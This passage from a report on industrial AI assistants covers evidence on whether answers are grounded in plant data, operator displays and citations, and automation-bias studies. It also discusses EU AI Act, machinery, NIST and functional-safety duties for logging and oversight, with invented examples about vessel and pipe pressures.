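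Detectors can find many of these errors, but they need suitable training. Ivanov and colleagues scored how precisely detectors located the faulty text, with 1 as a perfect score. General-purpose models given no examples scored 0.66 to 0.68, and a small model trained on ToolHACE scored 0.79. Detectors trained on errors in ordinary text and document-based answers scored at most 0.44. A plant that buys a general "hallucination detector" should therefore test it on the plant's own tool outputs before relying on it. For short structured readings, having software print the value, unit and status together is probably safer.

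### When one agent briefs another

In some systems, one agent reads and summarises the sources, and another writes the answer from that summary. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether warnings about weak evidence survive this step. They wrote 100 sets of web pages in which every page repeated a fictional claim from one unreliable source. A model summarised the pages, and the same model then answered from the summary without seeing the pages.

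The table gives the number of cases out of 100. The last three columns count answers that wrongly presented the claim as established.

| Model | Recognised the weak source when asked | Given only its own summary | Summary plus its own source label | Summary plus a label from Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
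| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak sources when asked, but its prose summaries usually left out the warning. Adding its own label reduced the wrong answers from 76 to 3. A label written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as one written as structured data. With correct labels, the models accepted all 384 claims in the matched tests with good sources, so they had not just become more cautious.

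Suppose a plant agent reads in a shift log that vessel V-101 "should be depressurised by now" and tells a second agent, which is preparing the maintenance plan, that the vessel is depressurised. If the software attached "shift log entry, no pressure reading" to the claim, the second agent could pass that warning on to the crew. The software should also keep the receipt identifiers attached to the claim, so that anyone can check the original source.

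The label has to be right because the answering models mostly followed it. When Jiao and colleagues used a weaker model that labelled some unreliable sources as independent, the answering models presented 159 of 164 claims from those sources as established. Software can reliably label a claim as a historian reading or a log entry based on which tool returned it. It is harder to tell whether three work orders contain three observations or copies of one guess. In a separate test that changed only which pages cited which, just three of 12 models clearly adjusted their answers. Each briefing in these tests contained only one claim, whereas a shift handover may contain dozens.

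## How operators see and use source information

A warning such as "shift log entry, no pressure reading" protects a maintenance crew only if someone reads and acts on it. The same is true of receipts, source lines and logic graphs. Some industrial assistants already display such information, but researchers have mostly tested its effects on people who do not work in industry.

### A plan and code that operators can read

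The Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. The stations typically lose at least 30 minutes when the beam is interrupted. The accelerator's control room has an assistant that retrieves data, writes scripts and, with approval, changes the machine's settings. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software framework behind the assistant. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at the accelerator.

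In their main example, a user asked the assistant to open and close the gaps of certain magnets and plot how the size of the beam changed. The interface lets an operator inspect such a request at several points:

- Before any tool runs, the system writes out a complete plan, including which results each step needs. The operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps.
- The model's scripts appear in notebooks, where the operator can read and edit them.
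- Before a script writes to the control system, the software stops and waits for approval. The Advanced Light Source requires this for every write.
- After the run, the notebooks, logs and results remain as a record.

A tutorial with simulated wind-farm data shows how this could help someone check an answer. A user asks which turbines have underperformed over the past two weeks. The first step's output shows that the system interpreted this as 26 July to 9 August 2025, and a later step reports 336 wind measurements. Two weeks contain 336 hours, so an operator who knows that the measurements are hourly can see that none are missing. A wrong start date, which caused two of the Greek grid assistant's errors, would also be visible.

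The assistant cut the preparation of the magnet experiment from several hours to a few minutes. The time saved would be smaller if the operator read the script as carefully as one written by a colleague. Neither paper reports whether operators would notice a mistake in a plan or script.

Requiring approval before writes protects the machine from wrong commands, but a question that only reads data can go through without approval. An assistant with the same rule could tell a crew that V-101 was depressurised without anyone having reviewed the query. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) calls agentic AI a credible production technology for such sites, so more operators will probably have to work with interfaces like this one.

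### Explanations that cite their sources

Plan approval suits long experiments better than quick questions about a faulty machine. *Trustworthy-by-Design Generative AI Assistants for Industrial Troubleshooting* (Jadhav, Papadakis and Baryannis, 2026) describes an assistant for a company that makes products to order. Language models extract components, faults and remedies from the company's documents, and experts check these facts before they are added to a graph. The assistant answers from this graph and cites the entries it used, which include details of their source documents. This is meant to help users distinguish content backed by data from the model's assumptions.

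Experts rated 71 of the assistant's answers to complex questions. They judged 48 fully correct, 15 entirely wrong and eight somewhere in between. Every incorrect answer was also incomplete, and the experts' comments pointed to missing items. This is a problem for source-based explanations, because a citation shows only what the assistant used, not what it missed. Experts could spot the gaps, but the assistant is meant for less experienced staff and for customers, who often could not. Jadhav and colleagues leave for future work whether users benefit from the explanations and rely on them appropriately.

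Other assistants hide the intermediate steps. In *FIDES*, Casciani, Italia and colleagues describe one that turns questions into formal instructions for simulation and verification software, and they demonstrate it on a small Lego factory. A manager can ask whether the line might get stuck or how long it needs to make 20 pieces, and receive a short answer in plain language. However, Casciani and colleagues acknowledge that the user cannot easily verify the instructions behind the answer. If the model mistakenly set the simulation to 200 pieces instead of 20, the manager might never find out.

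### Four displays for the same question

A plant that wants to show operators whether an answer is grounded has four main options. The examples in the table are invented.

| Display | What the operator sees after asking about V-101 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inline citation | "The pressure is 0.2 bar gauge", followed by a link | A live reading and a manual look alike until someone opens the link |
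| Query and time beside the answer | "V-101, pressure transmitter, 0.2 bar gauge, status good, measured at 02:14" | It takes up space, and the operator still has to notice a wrong vessel or an old time |
| Label for an answer without plant data | "General information, not plant data: vessels like this are usually near 0.2 bar after venting" | Someone may copy the number without the label |
| Withheld answer | "No current pressure reading for V-101. Check the local gauge." | It may block a correct answer |

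For readings, showing the query and its time is probably best, because the operator can then check the main facts without opening anything. The Greek assistant's Results block already does something similar.

A label on the answer suits general questions, such as how a relief valve works, and the surrounding software should write it rather than the model. For questions about the state of equipment that someone is about to open, withholding the answer seems safer than labeling it, because an operator could easily mistake a typical value for a measurement. The message should list the missing information. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an assistant based on GPT-4o prompted the user for more information when a situation was ambiguous, which is more useful to an operator than a bare refusal.

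### Citations raise trust, but few people check them

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online to test how citations affect trust. Participants each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants got relevant links, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

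Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression that controlled for traits such as age and education, citations added 0.39 points to trust, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Even these irrelevant citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points.

Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. They report no separate test of whether the 0.13-point increase with random citations differs from zero. They also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. It is safer to conclude that relevant citations raised trust a little and that random ones raised it less, if at all.

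Participants checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and 114 of the 197 people who saw citations never checked one. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. People had less trust in the answers they checked, but they may have checked because they already had doubts, so this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust.

The study also did not measure whether the answers were right, so it cannot show whether citations helped anyone avoid a mistake.

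### When the source contradicts the answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 adults in the United States, recruited online. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI system, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

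| Supplied with the AI's answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Average time when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 minutes |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 minutes |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 minutes |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 minutes |

Showing sources without an explanation helped people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. But more than two thirds of people still agreed with the wrong answers, and adding an explanation removed most of the benefit. Agreement was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people got right unaided, which made many of the wrong answers seem plausible.

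The effect of explanations matters in industrial plants because an assistant usually surrounds its evidence with fluent prose. The turbine assistant, for example, showed a correct logic graph beside a doubtful explanation of what the signals meant. For safety-relevant answers, it may be better to put the evidence first and keep the prose short.

As in the study by Ding and colleagues, most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Those who clicked were still usually wrong, even though the sources were relevant and mostly accurate. Sources can also make people overconfident. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, participants' average confidence in their own answers was 5.43 on a seven-point scale with sources and 4.92 without.

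Twenty-nine participants, fewer than one in ten, wrote that they had rejected answers because sources were missing. A plant should therefore not expect operators to notice that a source is absent, and an explicit label is safer.

People also noticed some contradictions. They agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so this result depends heavily on those three. Still, it suggests that putting conflicting facts next to each other makes mistakes easier to spot. An operator who asks about V-101 and sees "V-102" beside the answer has a better chance of catching the error than one who has to open a link to find it.

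### Highlighting, stated uncertainty and warnings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people use AI answers. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and following it, which researchers often mix up. Nearly all the studies measured whether people followed the answer. A display could therefore reduce how often people follow wrong answers without researchers knowing whether those people noticed that the answers lacked support.

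The review suggests that specific cues work better than general ones. Highlighting the words a model is least confident about has changed people's behaviour, and so have explicit statements that no source data exist. Blanchard and colleagues think a company's chatbot is unlikely to include such a statement unprompted. Plant software, however, can add one automatically whenever no tool has returned data.

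General warnings did much worse. For example, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising and improved error checking in three domains. For the Greek assistant, such a description might be "sometimes retrieves generation when asked for load", so the operator would know what to compare.

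Kim and colleagues, summarizing earlier experiments, note that some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on AI appropriately and others do not. Hedges that the model writes itself seem a poor choice for a plant, because they tracked errors only weakly in *Wrong with Confidence*. A sensor's "uncertain" status or the age of a reading gives the operator a concrete reason for doubt.

### Automation bias among professionals

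Unlike online participants, who have little reason to check an answer carefully, operators have training and may face the consequences of a mistake. This may not protect them from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. EU law also addresses this bias.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of automation bias. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having contrary information. For example, a worker might open V-101 because the assistant called it depressurised, even though a gauge shows otherwise. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. An operator might miss a rising pressure, for instance, because the assistant has not mentioned it. Source information can help only with commission errors, because in an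 omission error there is no answer to attach it to.

Experience helps, but perhaps not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion had a dramatic effect on the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

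| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar trend among physicians and medical students diagnosing ear infections. It used an index of automation bias in which a value above 1 means the AI misled people towards wrong diagnoses. The index fell from 1.4 for students to 0.9 for physicians with at least 11 years of experience.

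There is also evidence that the problem may be smaller in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the outcome. The survey suggests that such participants have no incentive to review the AI's advice. The radiologists are an important counterexample because they were experts doing a familiar task, although they were reading for an experiment.

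The radiologists were first given ten correct suggestions to build their trust in the system, and operator training could have the same effect by accident. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, warns that simulator training can foster "implicit trust" in automation, partly because trainees rarely question a setup their instructors have prepared. Automated aids can also make people cross-check information less often, according to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. A plant could counter both effects by including wrong and unsupported answers in its training exercises.

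*Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) cites a flight-simulator experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which imperfect automation harmed performance more when it supported decisions than when it only gave information. This is a reason to be cautious about verdicts such as "safe to open", even if a tool computed them. The display should show the reading and the limit next to the verdict so that operators can compare the two themselves.

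### Decision support during an alarm flood

In *Managing the unexpected*, a study closer to plant work, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were staff who knew the process. All had to deal with three faults, with different kinds of support for different groups.

The most relevant comparison is between two groups, each with 21 people included in the analysis. Both groups had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. One also had an AI system that detected the fault, described its possible consequences and gave a short list of recovery steps suited to the situation.

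In the two simpler scenarios, which concerned the pressure in a methanol tank, the group with AI support reacted faster and restored the pressure sooner, and both differences were highly significant. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating or shutting down. The AI made almost no measurable difference in this scenario, except that the group using it acknowledged more alarms. With only 21 people per group, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but the result does not support the hope that an assistant helps most when operators are busiest.

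In the simplest scenario, people with AI support also opened fewer procedures. This was efficient because the advice was based on those procedures, but if the advice had been wrong, they would have seen less of the text that could have revealed the mistake. Amazu and colleagues did not test wrong advice, so their study cannot show how many people would have caught it.

Checking sources also takes time that an operator may not have. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they did not. If each check took an operator that extra minute, ten checks would take more than half of the 18 minutes. A plant reading should be quicker to check than a web page, but only if the display makes it easy to check. During an alarm flood, the value, time and status should be visible without a click, while the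 full trace can wait until the plant is stable.

### What nobody seems to have tested

None of these experiments tested whether industrial operators can tell grounded answers from ungrounded ones, and such a study may not exist. The radiologists and physicians were practising professionals but did not work in plants. None of the 18 studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues was set in a plant or control room.

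The assistant planned for a particle detector at CERN should provide some data from real operators. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* describes an alert panel where operators will be able to mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. This feedback will help find faults in the assistant, but it is a poor measure of whether operators notice unsupported answers, because an operator who misses an error will mark the answer as correct.

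A proper test would need planted errors. Researchers could show experienced operators a mix of good answers, six-hour-old readings, readings from the wrong vessel and values that no tool had returned. Different groups would see different displays, both in quiet conditions and during a simulated alarm flood. The researchers could measure how many errors of each kind the operators caught, how many good answers they rejected, and how long they took.

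## Record-keeping duties in law and industrial guidance

A plant may have to keep records of its assistant, even though researchers have not yet shown which display helps industrial operators notice an unsupported answer. The most detailed duties are in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It binds *providers*, who develop an AI system and market it or put it into service under their own name, and *deployers*, who use one at work. A plant that builds and uses its own assistant is both a provider and a deployer.

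The Act's rules on logs, instructions and human oversight apply only to *high-risk* systems, so a plant has to settle that classification first.

### When an assistant is high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

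Ordinary manufacturing is not on that list, so the metal-printing, welding and dry-air assistants could be high-risk only through the product route, for example as part of a machine. The Greek grid assistant belongs to a listed sector, and the turbine assistants probably would too if their plants were in the EU.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, a system in a listed sector is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the organisation that uses it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same assistant could therefore be high-risk at a national gas network but unregulated at a small local one.

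The meaning of "safety component" changed in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. A component now qualifies in either of two cases:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property;
- its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The amendment also excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance", or of optimisation, automation or convenience, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

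The article excludes only the *non-safety* aspects of user assistance, which is narrower than an exemption for every assistant that only answers questions. A vendor might find some support for the broader reading in the amendment's introductory recitals, which state that a system intended solely for user assistance has no safety function, but the article takes precedence over a recital. Helping someone find the lunch menu or the right form is a non-safety aspect, but telling a crew whether a pipe is under pressure is hard to describe that way.

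### Where the draft guidelines draw the line

The Commission's draft gives examples from the listed sectors. The table combines the European Commission's descriptions with the classifications in McCann FitzGerald's summary.

| AI system | Draft classification | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk | It meets the definition of a safety component |
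| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | High-risk | It concerns critical functions |
| Warning to a grid control centre about a likely outage | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
| Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline | Not high-risk | Existing safety systems still work independently |
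| Patrol robot in a heating plant | Not high-risk | It can detect a danger but cannot intervene |

These examples are difficult to reconcile. The patrol robot is outside the high-risk category partly because it only detects things, but so does a pressure sensor, and the draft counts detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm as a safety function. The two grid examples are also similar, since both systems find anomalies and leave the decision to a person. The best explanation is probably that staff rely on information from the high-risk systems for a critical function, while the other systems add a warning to safeguards that would work without them.

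A system that leaves the final decision to a person can still be high-risk. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that under the draft, the intended purpose is decisive even when a human is involved. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. If a brochure says the software will "confirm isolation before work starts", that could therefore matter more than the fact that it has no access to the valves.

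The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) carry little authority for now. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May, before the new definition of a safety component became law. It plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor.

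### An assistant for a gas network

In an invented case, the state has designated a gas network operator as a critical entity. The operator has an assistant that answers questions but cannot operate anything. Before a crew cuts into a pipe, a technician asks whether the section has been vented. The assistant replies, "Yes, the section is at 0.0 bar gauge."

The argument for treating the assistant as high-risk is that a false answer could get people killed, which fits the second half of the definition whatever the vendor calls the product. The answer also concerns a situation that may directly lead to physical harm, and the technician's involvement does not change the assistant's purpose.

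One argument against applying Annex III is that the crew should have a permit and a gauge of its own, so the assistant is only one precaution among several. Another is that Annex III covers only systems *intended* as safety components. If the provider intended the assistant for searching manuals and past work orders, an occasional question about pressure does not obviously change its purpose.

Which argument is stronger depends on how the operator uses the answer. If the work procedure accepts it as evidence that the pipe is vented, the assistant functions as a safety component, and high-risk seems the better reading. If the procedure requires a separate measurement and the instructions forbid using the assistant as a substitute, the assistant probably falls outside the high-risk category. An assistant that only explains manuals is easier to classify. For digital infrastructure, the Commission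 lists AI-based interaction with a technical user guide for network maintenance among the systems without a direct safety function.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must normally supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. With such a disclaimer in place, a gas network that bought a general assistant and wrote it into a venting procedure could have all the provider's duties but little of the information needed to meet them.

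The Act also lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a narrow task.

### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for the product route.

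Assistants already in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor that installs one assistant in November 2027 could sell the identical product for years without the logs that the Act would otherwise require.

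The exemption may not last long for language-model assistants. Vendors regularly retire hosted models, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4.1, so a plant may have to replace its assistant's central component. Whether a new model is a "significant change" in the assistant's design is unsettled, but it seems hard to call it minor, since changing the system prompt alone drastically changed AgentAM's behaviour. An air-gapped plant that runs its own copy of a model could keep the design unchanged for much longer.

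### Logs, instructions and oversight

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* reproduces the provision. The logs must give a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and they must cover events relevant for

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or a substantial modification of it;
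- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Future of Life Institute reproduces this duty for providers, and SpringLex reproduces it for deployers. At an air-gapped plant, the logs may never leave the site, so the plant alone would have to keep them.

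Six months is a short time to keep the trace of an answer about industrial equipment. If a technician postpones an inspection because of an assistant's answer and the equipment fails a year later, the trace may have been deleted. A plant could reasonably keep the trace for as long as it keeps any record that relies on the answer. The requirement that the retention period suit the purpose supports this but does not specify a length.

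Article 13 of the Act also requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's capabilities, limitations and accuracy, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The instructions for the Greek assistant would presumably have to mention that it sometimes retrieves the wrong series.

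Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which misled even experienced radiologists. The Act mentions this danger particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which suggests that a purely advisory system can be high-risk.

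Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* sets out. They must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control it. A plant controls its own drawings and document register, so it could be failing in this duty if it let an assistant answer from a superseded drawing, even if the assistant cited the drawing accurately.

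The 2026 amendment left all of these articles unchanged, apart from their dates.

### What the gas assistant would have to log

Suppose the gas network's assistant is high-risk. Article 12 does not list the events it must record, so the provider has to derive them from the article's purposes. A reasonable set might be:

| Event | Why it is relevant |
|---|---|
| The question, the answer and the time | Investigators need to know what the crew was told |
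| Each tool call, with its arguments, returned value and status | It shows whether the answer had any evidence behind it |
| A missing tool, failed call or incomplete result | Models often fabricate answers in these conditions |
| An answer that the software withheld or a user reported as wrong | The provider and the network both need it for monitoring |
| A change of model, system prompt or tools | It may be a substantial modification |

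A log of only questions and answers, as in the first row, could not show whether the 0.0 bar figure came from a transmitter or from the model's memory. Logs without tool calls therefore probably could not serve the first purpose in Article 12, although a provider might argue that the first row is enough because it records how people used the system.

### Must the log link each answer to its query?

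No article of the Act expressly requires a link from an answer to its supporting query, but the general wording may imply one.

The argument against starts with Article 12 itself, which sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The list, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, includes the reference database that the system searched and the input data that led to a match. Such a log is close to a provenance record because it ties a result to its evidence. One can infer from the list's limited scope that lawmakers left providers of infrastructure systems free to choose what their logs contain. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions likewise does not extend to critical infrastructure.

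The argument for linking each answer to the call it came from relies on the purpose of the logs, which is to help people recognise risks. If the assistant read two pipe sections in one turn and reported the wrong pressure, an investigator would need to know which call the answer came from to recognise the risk. The "appropriate" level of traceability is surely higher for an answer that people's lives depend on than for a demand forecast.

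Together, these arguments suggest that the log should at least show which calls belong to which question and answer, since otherwise no one could use it to trace how the system functioned. They give weaker support for a duty to link every number or sentence to a particular call. A provider could meet the apparent minimum with an ordinary trace and a turn identifier, without the Greek assistant's typed facts or Basu's signed receipts, and Article 12 does not mention signatures.

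### Must the operator see the source?

The duty to log is separate from any duty to display. A complete trace on a server would help someone investigate an accident, but it would not help the technician prevent it.

Articles 13 and 14 never mention sources, so a provider could argue that it does not have to show them. Article 14 also calls for oversight measures proportionate to the risk and allows a provider to leave some of them to the deployer. Training, a warning in the instructions and a rule that crews take their own measurement might be enough.

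The argument for displaying a number's source and age is that the technician must be able to interpret the output correctly. Nobody can interpret "0.0 bar gauge" correctly without knowing both. Being able to disregard an answer also helps little if the technician has no reason to suspect it. Training and general warnings are weak substitutes, because such warnings have changed people's behaviour little in experiments.

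The argument for a display seems stronger for an assistant that reports the state of equipment. Showing the tag, the time and the status beside the value meets the objection directly. The law does not explicitly require this display, and a court could accept another measure that worked as well, but the provider would need evidence that it did. For general questions about how a valve works, a link that the technician can open would probably be enough.

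Standards may eventually settle the point. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. As of October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps updating. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the articles on logs, transparency and oversight. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that the May draft covers only classification.

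If the gas assistant is not high-risk, none of these duties applies. The provider must still mark generated text as artificial in a machine-readable way, a duty that has covered older systems since 2 December 2026. This mark does not help establish an answer's provenance, because grounded and invented answers both carry it. The Act also requires measures to support staff's AI literacy, but it no longer requires a sufficient level of literacy.

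### Machinery with safety software

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation binds manufacturers of machines sold in the EU and, as adopted, applies from 20 January 2027. Its recording rules are more specific than the AI Act's. A machine's control system must keep a tracing log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine went on sale, and the log must be available for five years after each upload. If the control system has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, it must also allow data on its software's safety-related decisions to be recorded, and that data must remain available for one year. Both records are for demonstrating conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request.

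These rules would rarely apply to an assistant that answers questions, because it is not part of the control system. They would apply if a manufacturer used a language model to decide whether a guard may open. Even then, the record would be kept for one year for the authorities and would not show the person beside the machine where an answer came from.

The 2026 amendment removed machinery from direct application of most of the AI Act and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, transparency and oversight, as well as the provider's duty to retain logs. The list does not include Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to retain them. A factory that uses an AI-equipped machine could therefore have lighter record-keeping duties than a gas network, unless the Commission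 or national law fills the gap.

### Guidance for operational technology

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and partner countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and is not binding.

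The agencies are much blunter about language models than the AI Act is. They advise that such models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these environments. They also want people to remain responsible for critical decisions, and systems to be able to fail safely.

This advice does not rule out an assistant that reports a pressure, since the crew still decides whether to cut the pipe. But if the assistant answers "yes, it is safe to cut" and nobody checks, it comes close to making that decision itself. To follow the advice, a plant could leave such verdicts to fixed software or a qualified person. The document gives principles but no log format, so a plant would still have to decide how to tie answers to queries.

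### The NIST profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile is voluntary and is meant for organisations in any sector that develop or use generative AI.

One of its suggested actions, which comes closer to this problem than anything in the AI Act, is for organisations to review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before deployment and during continued monitoring. For a plant, this could mean regularly sampling answers and checking whether the cited query returned the stated value. It also suggests verifying the provenance of training and testing data, and checking that data used in retrieval-augmented generation is grounded.

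Much of the profile's material on provenance concerns whether a text or image came from a person or a model, and where training data originated. A company could follow that part carefully and still not know which transmitter a pressure reading came from. Mylonas and colleagues cite the NIST framework and this profile as the source of their rule that every number must come from a logged computation. The rule applies the profile sensibly to a control room, but it is far stricter than the profile.

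### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety concerns systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as an automatic shutdown. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, is binding only where a law, regulator or contract makes it so. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding, and its software tables do not recommend using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above. The standard predates today's language models, but an engineer would have great difficulty justifying the use of one inside a shutdown function.

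*Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), a technical report from 2024, covers AI more broadly. It contains guidance rather than requirements, and ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, TS 22440, that builds on it. The report distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, AI that engineers use to develop one, AI outside the function that can indirectly affect it, and AI isolated well enough to have no effect on it.

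A read-only assistant can affect a protection even if it has no connection to the shutdown system. The crew at the gas pipe is protected partly by a person checking that the pipe is vented, and if that person relies on the assistant, its answers affect the crew's protection. Vendors will be tempted to put a read-only assistant in the isolated group because it lacks that connection, but this is reasonable only for protections such as a relief valve, which opens at its set pressure regardless of the assistant's answers.
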